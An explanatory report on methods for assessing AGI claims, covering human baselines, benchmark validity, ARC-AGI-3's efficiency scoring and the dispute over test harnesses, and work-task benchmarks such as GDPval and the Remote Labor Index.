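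Their protocol has three steps. The assessor first tests the system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each task should target a particular ability and be held out from developers. The tasks should range from easy for people to possible for only a few, and their formats should vary, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. Burnell and colleagues also want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. Google needs such an audit more than most because it develops the Gemini models and would otherwise be evaluating its own work. It has also begun to work on trust in benchmark results. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial that uses cryptographically secure environments.

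Next, a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues chose this level because real-world tasks often require knowledge from formal education.

In the third step, the assessor builds a cognitive profile. For each faculty, the assessor estimates what percentage of the human sample the system outperforms and how uncertain that figure is. Some of the uncertainty comes from tasks that are poorly worded, are too similar to each other, or measure the wrong thing. Some comes from the system, which may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

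Burnell and colleagues interpret a score below the human median on any faculty as a significant weakness, and say that a system that lags behind humans on even one faculty clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Few people would pass that test if lagging means scoring below the median. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. A system that is just above the median on every faculty is therefore more consistent than most people, though it may not be outstanding at anything.

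The paper's profiles describe three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues could not have built profiles of real systems from existing tests, because they found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests for other faculties were public, so developers could have trained on them.

### New tests for the missing faculties

To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind ran a competition in March and April 2026 on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. Burnell and colleagues invited tests of the four faculties and of executive functions, and offered $200,000 in prizes.

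One of the prizes for executive functions went to Turn Bench, a set of simple games that its co-creator describes in a blog post (zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*). In the farm games, a player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes halfway through, and the player may then have to abandon the farm. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, spent five days building a farm that it could no longer finish in time. Its output described this as a critical mistake, but it then kept building. In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures beat which, and in one version these matchups reverse partway through.

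The models' failures on Turn Bench resemble what psychologists look for in tests of flexibility. But the benchmark provides little evidence about human performance, because only five people tried the battle games, all of whom found them trivial. zxsimon also acknowledges having no evidence that success in the games carries over to real work, and worries that the models may not have used their full abilities. Since anyone can play the games online, an assessor would have to write new versions.

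*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) covers the four faculties that Burnell and colleagues found neglected, with 98 items on learning, 90 on metacognition, 116 on social cognition and 60 on attention. The learning items use an invented vocabulary, so a system can't rely on familiar words. Each task follows an established psychological experiment and includes conditions designed to detect shortcuts. Its creators publicly registered their plans for five tasks in advance, which makes it harder to adjust an analysis to fit the results. They developed a sixth task during the Kaggle competition and describe it as exploratory.

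Google has since turned to testing whether models can answer easy questions reliably. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced a test of 544 prompts in November. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the prompts cover 20 basic skills, such as counting and reading, and come in groups of four, with one original question and three variations. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a further $50,000 is available to people who find simple tasks that the best models still fail.

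This supplies some of the very easy material that tests for ranking adults leave out. But a score of 92.4% is hard to interpret without a human score, because people also make mistakes. Someone who gets each of four similar questions right 98% of the time, with independent errors, will get all four right only 92% of the time. An assessor who requires a system to be consistent has to score people by the same rule.

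### Building a human baseline

An assessor who wants a percentile has to recruit people, and each decision about them can change the result.

Burnell and colleagues ask for a representative sample but don't name a country, although education and familiarity with tests vary a great deal between countries. The assessor should name the population and set quotas for age, sex, region and education. Recruiting online is convenient, but it selects people who are comfortable with computers and willing to answer questions for money. Tests in English also favour native speakers, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are not culturally neutral.

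Participants paid a flat fee earn the most per hour by clicking through as fast as possible. Their careless answers lower the human scores and so make the AI look better. A reasonable hourly rate with a bonus for correct answers gives participants a reason to try, and attracts some people who would ignore a very small payment. A few very easy questions can identify people who aren't reading, but the assessor should decide in advance whom to exclude, to avoid the temptation to remove low scorers until the baseline looks right.

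People, unlike machines, get tired after an hour or two of puzzles, so the assessor should split the tests over several sessions and vary their order. Equal time limits aren't necessarily fair, because a system may read a long document in seconds or work on a puzzle for an hour. Unless speed is part of the ability being tested, people should have enough time for most of them to finish. The assessor should report how long both the people and the system took.

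Burnell and colleagues want the people taking the tests to have the same tools as the system. That is easy to arrange for a calculator or a search engine, but harder for notes. Many systems write out their reasoning before they answer, much as a person would with pencil and paper. A memory test that doesn't let people take notes therefore compares unaided people with a system that takes notes. People tested at home may also use an AI to answer the questions, and the human baseline would then partly reflect the AI's performance, so at least some of the sample should take the tests under supervision.

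**Sample size.** For a system near the human median, the margin of error is about 10 percentile points either way with a sample of 100 people, 5 with 400, and 3 with 1,000. Measuring high percentiles requires more people, because a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing nobody from the top 1% of the population. A handful of testers can show that a task is possible, but little else. If 45% of people would lose a game, five people chosen at random would still all win about one time in twenty. For *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, which was enough to show that people could solve them all without training, but not how a typical adult would score.

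The assessor should publish these decisions with the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, is a useful model. It asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, performance and resources, how the assessor recruited them, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Assessors who report no human baseline should explain why and give another point of comparison.

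### How the comparison group changes the rank

Suppose an assessor gives three groups a 100-point test on company accounts, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are, and about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of their group's average.

| Group | Average | Standard deviation | Percentile for a score of 70 | Percentile for a score of 80 |
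|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50 | 15 | 91st | 98th |
| Adults who finished upper secondary school | 55 | 14 | 86th | 96th |
| Working bookkeepers | 75 | 10 | 31st | 69th |

A system that scores 70 outperforms nine in ten adults but does worse than two-thirds of bookkeepers. The choice of comparison group also affects how fast AI seems to improve. When the system's score rises from 70 to 80, it gains 7 percentile points among all adults but 38 among bookkeepers.

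DeepMind's protocol includes specialist knowledge of law, medicine and finance in its memory faculty. Most adults know little about these subjects, so a system could reach a very high percentile on medical questions while knowing less than a newly qualified doctor. The assessor should also test specialists in each subject and report their results separately. A general sample is a sensible standard for attention or everyday reasoning, because few people specialise in either.

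### Whether a test measures the same ability in a machine

A percentile is informative only if the test measures the same thing in people and in machines. Psychologists face a similar problem when they use one test in two countries, but it is worse with machines because people in both countries have similar brains.

An adult who can spell can easily count the letter "r" in "raspberry", but language models usually receive text in chunks that may be several letters long. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no points for letters and words, partly because it had trouble identifying the letters within these chunks. In a person, such a score would suggest a reading difficulty, but GPT-4 could summarise an article well.

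People find it hard to hold a list of digits in mind and reverse it, which is why psychologists use the task to test short-term memory. A language model doesn't have to hold the list in the same way, because the digits remain in the text it is processing. GPT-4 received full marks for this part of the test but scored only 2 out of 10 for working memory overall.

The two frameworks disagree about how to assess long-term memory. Many systems keep old conversations in a long prompt or search a file of notes. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such methods as workarounds that hide a missing ability, and warn that they break down when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and judge how well it keeps track of information rather than how it does so. They admit that this can make a test invalid when, for example,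 a system can search the internet for the answers to a history quiz meant to test its memory.

An assessor can partly avoid the dispute by making the task longer. If note-taking is a poor substitute for memory, a system that relies on it should do worse as the weeks pass and the notes pile up. If the system still does as well as people after two months, the objection that it doesn't "really" remember matters much less in practice.

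### Evidence from existing benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks with different labels measure different things. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and left out eight benchmarks that had scoring problems or barely separated the models. Model rankings were often as similar between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks as between benchmarks with the same label. If reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities, the rankings should be more similar within each label than across the two.

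They checked this against the answers to individual questions, using a standard formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when the two are equal, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues predicted answers they had set aside, first using one ability per model and then using a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

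Estimating a separate ability for each benchmark improved the predictions by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge. That was less than the 0.016 improvement for two reasoning benchmarks, so the "reasoning" and "knowledge" labels didn't mark a real division. The method can detect a division, though. The improvement was 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other tested whether they refuse harmless ones.

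Among benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format (such as multiple choice) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. An assessor who tests attention with multiple-choice questions and social cognition with essays marked by an AI could easily mistake a difference between formats for a difference between faculties. This is a good reason to follow DeepMind's advice and use several formats for each faculty.

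A benchmark can also measure something other than what its name suggests. The BBQ benchmark is meant to detect social bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests.

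These results don't prove that machines lack separate abilities. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, which is why the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory has general intelligence at the top. Psychologists find the narrower abilities by accounting for the general one and looking at what remains. Desai and colleagues did not take that step but suggest it for future work. Most of the benchmarks they studied also weren't designed to isolate an ability the way a psychological experiment does. Their results are a strong reason not to build a cognitive profile from existing benchmarks, but they give less reason to doubt that anyone could design better ones.

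Benchmark designers often don't check what they are measuring. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, 32.4% compared the results with a human baseline, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

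Hendrycks and colleagues use GSM8K to test arithmetic, and Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. But its questions also require reading comprehension, and models have done much worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because they had seen some of the originals. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of general logical reasoning, though people sometimes treat it as a measure of that ability.

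Bean and colleagues recommend defining the ability precisely, choosing representative tasks, keeping some questions private and analysing the errors. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean recalls one academic reviewer replying that these were in some sense "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper". That is fair, but their literature review found that researchers often neglect them. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out more recent work and many of the benchmarks that companies publish themselves. When two experts assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

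An assessor can run several of these checks before testing the target system. The assessor can give the tasks to a dozen other models and see whether scores on the attention tasks correlate more with one another than with scores on the reasoning tasks. The assessor can also compare people's mistakes with models' mistakes. If people fail an attention task when there are more distractions, but a model fails when the question is longer, the task probably isn't measuring the same thing in both.

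Even a test that passes these checks may not predict how a system will perform at work. Psychologists have decades of evidence linking human test scores to job success, but zxsimon notes that little such evidence exists for language models. Burnell and colleagues also say that researchers have yet to establish what a weakness in one faculty means in practice. Until they do, an assessor can more safely report that a system outscored 80% of adults on six attention tasks than that it pays attention better than 80% of adults.

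## Testing how a system learns unfamiliar tasks, and setting the test conditions

A high score on a cognitive test shows that a system can do the task, but not how much practice it needed. A bookkeeping system might handle every common accounting package because its training data included many examples of them, then fail at a firm that uses its own codes. A new employee would make mistakes there too, but fewer each day. To find out whether a system can learn like that, an assessor has to give it an unfamiliar task and measure how much experience the system needs to master it.

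The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026 to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills, which is Chollet's definition of intelligence. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one harness and 99.9% with another, so an assessor has to choose the test conditions as carefully as the tasks.

### Why hidden questions are not enough

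A held-out test stops developers from training on its exact questions, but they can still train on millions of similar ones. In ARC Prize's first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and ARC Prize kept the scored puzzles private. But a developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles in the same format, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked.

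In the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize says it believes something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly interpreted 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use this colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The trace is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training, though it doesn't show how much that helped its score.

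ARC Prize therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public demonstrations and 110 are private. The designers also compared games with one another and considered two too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

Past experience can also mislead a system. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found that the models kept mistaking new games for ones they already knew. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, the 1970s arcade game, and wasted its moves. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the private games used for the leaderboard, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

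### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols, so a player needs only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Nothing moves until the player does, so quick reflexes don't help.

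ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, where they made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Each person could attempt a game only once. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. ARC Prize excluded people who raced through the games with little effort. It kept a game only if at least two people, usually out of about ten, completed every level.

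That is what ARC Prize means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. It doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that completion of the public games ranged from all ten players on one game to only two of fourteen on another. Overall, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts at these games, or 42%.

### How the efficiency score works

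ARC-AGI-3 measures experience in actions. Every move a player sends to the game counts as one action, while reasoning between moves counts for nothing. The score for a completed level is:

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here *a* is the number of actions the system took, and *h* is the human baseline, the median for first-time players who completed the level. If an even number of people completed it, ARC Prize uses the larger of the two middle values. An unfinished level scores zero.

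Suppose five people complete the third level of a game in 22, 31, 40, 58 and 90 actions, and the baseline is 40. A system that takes 50 actions has a ratio of 40/50, or 0.8, which is squared to give a score of 64%. A system that takes 80 actions scores only 25%, because squaring increases the penalty for extra actions. With 20 actions, the squared ratio would be 4, or 400%, but the score is capped at 115%, so one shortcut can't make up for many poor levels.

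Under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a game score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and the final score is the average over all games. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so 64% on the third level contributes 0.64 × 3/21, or about 9 percentage points. The game score is capped at the completed levels' share of the total weight, so a system that fails only the last level can score at most 15/21, or 71%. The formula printed in the ARC-AGI-3 paper also squares the per-level cap, which would allow 132% on a level, but *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual harness for such games, gives the official scorer's version, with a maximum of 115%.

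The human baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck, which affects what a score means. Weaker players drop out as a game gets harder, so on the last levels the system is compared with the median of the players who remain. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A system that scores 100% is therefore much better than an ordinary person at these games, and one that scores 40% is not far behind.

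The other is a limit on actions. To save money, ARC Prize stops a system that has taken five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible because that slow a system would earn less than 4% for the level anyway. But a stopped system never reaches the later levels. In a six-level game, a system that needed six times the baseline on level 2 and matched people on every other level would score 91% without the limit and 5% with it. An assessor who wants to measure systems that learn slowly at first should raise the limit, at least for a few games.

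### The harness dispute

A harness for ARC-AGI-3 controls what a model sees, remembers and may use, and whether it chooses one move at a time or several. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the benchmark does not specify these settings, so the assessor has to choose them.

ARC Prize initially wanted the official test to use as little harness as possible. It had hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested those harnesses on the other games. With a harness from Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that a score achieved with a specially engineered harness partly reflects the engineers' intelligence, and that the harness may not help with the next unfamiliar task.

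In July 2026, OpenAI tested a different kind of change by turning on two general-purpose settings that it already used in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official harness. Turning on the two settings raised its score to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to about a sixth.

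The first setting was whether Sol's reasoning was retained between moves. Sol writes out private reasoning before choosing a move, and the official harness deleted it after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them.

The second was compaction, which summarises the older part of a long conversation. The official harness instead deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 complete grids. In a long game, the harness would delete the results of Sol's early experiments while Sol still needed them.

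This was a developer's experiment on public games, but ARC Prize found a similar effect when it tested Astra on its leaderboard's 55 private games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives results for a standard harness, which carries forward notes the model selects, and a "provider adapter", which uses the developer's own methods for retaining reasoning and compacting conversations. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

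| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

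Astra did better with the provider's harness at the lowest effort setting than with the standard harness at the highest. The highest setting was also the cheapest with either harness, probably because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves to finish it.

Memory is the most likely explanation for most of the gap. With the standard harness, Astra had to put everything it would need later into its notes. It wrote them in its own shorthand, recording where the objects and controls were and which moves to make next. Its 62.7% therefore reflects skill in both writing notes and learning games. With the provider's harness, Astra could also reuse its earlier reasoning. On games it solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) with the provider's.

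### A common interface or the system as deployed

ARC Prize argues that the standard harness gives every model the same information through the same minimal interface, so a difference in scores is more likely to come from the models. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. A practical advantage is that an assessor can read the notes a model carries forward, while the reasoning retained in OpenAI's system is hidden.

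OpenAI argues that its models learned to work with retained reasoning and that customers use them that way, so removing it tests a system nobody would choose to use. The human testers also remembered what they were thinking one move earlier, so the provider's harness gives a closer comparison with people in this respect.

A common interface can also disadvantage some models more than others. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*, which covers results from December, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% with the standard harness and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8%. With their providers' harnesses, they score 100% and 97.5%. The gap shrinks from 20.5 points to 2.5, partly because scores can't exceed 100%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%.

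The standard harness is better for ranking models under one set of constraints. For an AGI assessment, the main result should come from the system as deployed, because the assessor wants to know what the system can do. A low score from a harness that deletes the system's reasoning is weak evidence that it can't learn. The assessor should report the standard result as well, because comparing the two shows how much performance depends on the developer's memory features.

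Assessors who test a system "as deployed" need to limit what that term covers, or developers will deploy whatever scores best on the test. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, completed every level with a harness that Nvidia built. An assessor should count a harness as part of the system only if ordinary customers can use the same features and nobody designed the harness for the test. OpenAI's two settings meet both conditions. The ARC-AGI-3 paper's evidence against specially engineered harnesses doesn't apply to these settings, because they contain no strategy for playing games.

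### What to fix in advance and report

Reporting a score without its test conditions can lead to bad comparisons. When OpenAI launched Astra, many people compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the same private games. But Astra's score came from the provider's harness and Sol's from the standard one, as TNW pointed out after making the same mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still much higher than Sol's score.

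The assessor can prevent this by fixing five conditions before testing and printing them next to every score.

| Condition | Rule | Astra, standard harness | Astra, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | List them; give people equivalent ones or label the difference | None added | None added |
| Memory | State what carries over between moves and between games | Notes the model keeps | Hidden reasoning and summaries |
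| Effort | Choose one level in advance or publish them all | Maximum; other levels scored 17.5% to 59.3% | High; other levels scored 96.7% to 98.6% |
| Attempts | Give every system the same number and report the average | One run at each level | One run at each level |
| Spending | Set a limit in advance and report the cost at retail prices | $26,098 | $18,817 |

Two scores are comparable only if these conditions match and the systems attempted the same tasks. Someone who wants to show that a new model is better than the old one should change only the model.

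Giving a system tools can turn one task into another. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. The human testers couldn't run code and had no scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

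Assessors also need a rule for memory between games. A system that keeps notes from earlier games and uses them in later ones has had more practice by the tenth game than at the first. The people played about nine games in a session, so some carry-over is fair. An assessor could either give the system the same number of games in a row or clear its memory before each game, and should report which.

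The choice of effort level would have changed Astra's standard score by up to 45 points. An assessor who tries six levels and publishes only the best result can inflate the score, as can one who allows extra attempts. A system with an even chance of solving a game has an 87.5% chance of solving it at least once in three independent attempts. ARC Prize's published testing policy is to use a single run, without averaging. This avoids choosing the best run but doesn't show how much the score would vary. Three fresh runs would be better, provided the developer keeps no data from the earlier ones. Until someone does that, readers should give little weight to the difference between Astra's 98.0% at low effort and 99.9% at high.

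Assessors should report spending separately because some harnesses raise scores just by spending more. *ARC Prize 2025* describes one from the company Poetiq that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Astra's better harness was also cheaper, so extra spending can't explain its gain. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs in the first table cost more. A spending limit is useful only if the assessor keeps to it or explains any exception.

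The assessor should also state which set of tasks the system attempted. With the same harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but the current policy describes them as harder than the private games on the leaderboard. A score on one set therefore doesn't reliably predict a score on the other.

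### What a near-perfect score shows

At maximum effort with the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. Since the baseline leaves out people who failed, this is strong evidence that Astra can learn small, unfamiliar worlds from less interaction than most people need. ARC Prize now finds that once a frontier model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

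Astra is less efficient by other measures. Its 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. The score also can't account for what Astra or the testers learned beforehand, including any similar games in Astra's training data.

A system can play a game efficiently without understanding it. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) makes the general point that people and models can be equally efficient without having learned the same rules. In one of ARC Prize's earlier replays, Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The mistake hurt its play on the second level, and it never recovered. Such luck is unlikely to explain Astra's result, because Astra also completed nearly all the later levels.

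ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI, and it kept to that position when others claimed that Astra had reached AGI. It reasons that the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, whereas much of the real world is open-ended. One of its co-founders, Mike Knoop, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize also ran a competition on a separate set of private games, and Faisal reports that the winning entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. This result supports ARC Prize's caution, because teams entered to do well on this one benchmark and a high score on it is little evidence that a system could learn bookkeeping.

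The benchmark can still separate models that use the standard harness, but models that use their providers' own harnesses already score close to the maximum. *Witness* (2026) extends the method to puzzle games with 20 levels and uses the same efficiency formula. Its human baseline is weaker because the players were members of the research team who hadn't seen the rules, not members of the public. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and wants it to test invention, with tasks that require new ideas. Scoring will be harder because nobody can know in advance the fewest actions needed to reach a new idea.

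### Letting judges invent the tasks

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" with no fixed set of tasks. It is named after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer could pass for a person in a text conversation. Contests based on Turing's idea rewarded tricks such as imitating typing errors, so Ng would test systems on work instead.

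The test-taker, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work and reveals nothing in advance. For example, the judge might train the test-taker as a call-centre operator and then have it take calls, with feedback along the way. An AI passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

This test has two advantages over ARC-AGI-3. Developers can't prepare for a task that only the judge knows, and learning a job from instructions, colleagues and complaints is much closer to what an employer needs than learning a puzzle without instructions. Ng also argues, correctly, that any fixed test covers only a narrow part of intelligence. A week in a call centre is also narrow, so the test becomes broad only when many judges set many different jobs.

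This freedom makes results hard to compare. One judge may choose an easy job and another an impossible one, and a judge who knows which test-taker is the AI may grade it differently. Ng doesn't say how many judges or jobs a pass requires, or whether the skilled human has done the job before. If the human has, the test compares a beginner with an expert, and the AI could fail even if it learned faster than any person.

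An assessor could fix much of this while keeping the tasks a surprise. Each judge would write a task and a marking scheme in private and give both to a third party before testing. Several professionals new to that job would do the task under the same conditions as the AI, and graders would mark the work without knowing who or what produced it. With ten judges and five professionals per task, this version would take 50 professionals several days each, so it suits a final check better than routine testing. The five conditions still apply, and memory matters even more than in the games, because a system that forgets its training within days will be of little use.

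## Testing performance on paid work

OpenAI's charter sets the standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Puzzles and cognitive tests are only indirect evidence that a system meets it, because few people are paid to solve them. An assessor can test the claim more directly by giving the system tasks that professionals are paid to do and comparing its output with theirs.

Results depend heavily on the test's design. In October 2025, experts rated the best AI's output at least as good as a professional's on nearly half of the tasks in the GDPval benchmark. On another benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, the best AI met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, the top score on that index was 41.3%.

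### Listing the work and drawing a sample

An assessor needs a list of paid work before choosing any tasks. For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the computer-based occupations with the highest total pay. They counted an occupation as computer-based if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, using the task lists in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. This gave them 44 of the 831 occupations with wage data. Workers in those 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

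*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses work that freelancers had already done. The researchers started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and removed those they couldn't test. They advertised in the other 43 and paid freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After adding some projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's categories.

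Neither set is a random sample of paid work. GDPval leaves out small occupations, and the Remote Labor Index includes only work that somebody was willing and allowed to sell. An assessor who has to judge a claim about "most" work should draw tasks at random in proportion to wages, so that an occupation with 1% of all wages supplies about ten tasks in every thousand. The alternative is to weight by number of projects, which can give a different answer. Manus, the best agent of October 2025, completed 2.5% of the index's projects but only 1.2% of their dollar value, because it succeeded on cheaper ones. (An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps without help.)

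Both benchmarks compare the AI with a single professional per task. This makes the AI's score hard to interpret, because nobody knows how a second professional would score. If another competent architect drew the same floor plan, judges might well prefer the original half the time. An assessor should therefore pay a second professional to do at least some of the tasks and have the judges grade that work the same way. A system that scores 45% would look much better if the second professionals scored 55% than if they scored 95%.

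The headline scores of both benchmarks also count a tie as a success. This is reasonable when deciding whether an AI could replace a professional, but the charter's word is "outperform". A system that wins 30% of its comparisons, ties 20% and loses 50% would score 50%, even though it loses more often than it wins. Assessors should publish wins and ties separately.

### GDPval and its blind comparisons

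Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other product that a professional made in response. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published 220 of them.

Experts in the same occupation then compared unlabelled work by the model and a professional on the 220 public tasks. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so evaluating one model required 1,980 comparisons of more than an hour each. That is about a year of full-time work for one person. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated better than or as good as the professional's. It was strongest on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was strongest on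 accuracy.

Removing the labels didn't make the comparisons completely blind. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An assessor can check for this by asking judges to guess which piece came from the AI. If they are nearly always right, their opinions of AI may have affected their grades.

Two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons. Disagreement is natural when people judge a sales presentation or a legal memo. Averaging over hundreds of comparisons removes much of the randomness, but not a preference that most judges share, such as one for longer documents. GDPval's 2025 scores are also for models several generations old, and an assessor would need new tasks because the 220 tasks are public.

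### The Remote Labor Index and the reasonable client

Each project in the Remote Labor Index consists of a client's brief, input files and the professional's finished work. In one, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. In another, a tree-care company needs a 60-second animated advertisement to fit a voiceover. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the 240 projects private.

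Three judges compare the AI's files with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work, with the majority deciding. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed marking schemes, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. Unlike GDPval's experts, these judges know which version is the AI's.

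Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. Judges agree easily when nearly all the work is unacceptable, as it was in Mazeika and colleagues' study. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of projects, without looking at them, would agree 94.2% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AIs' work becomes more complex. How well judges agree matters more now that the best system succeeds on two projects in five, and an assessor should report agreement separately for the work that at least one judge accepted.

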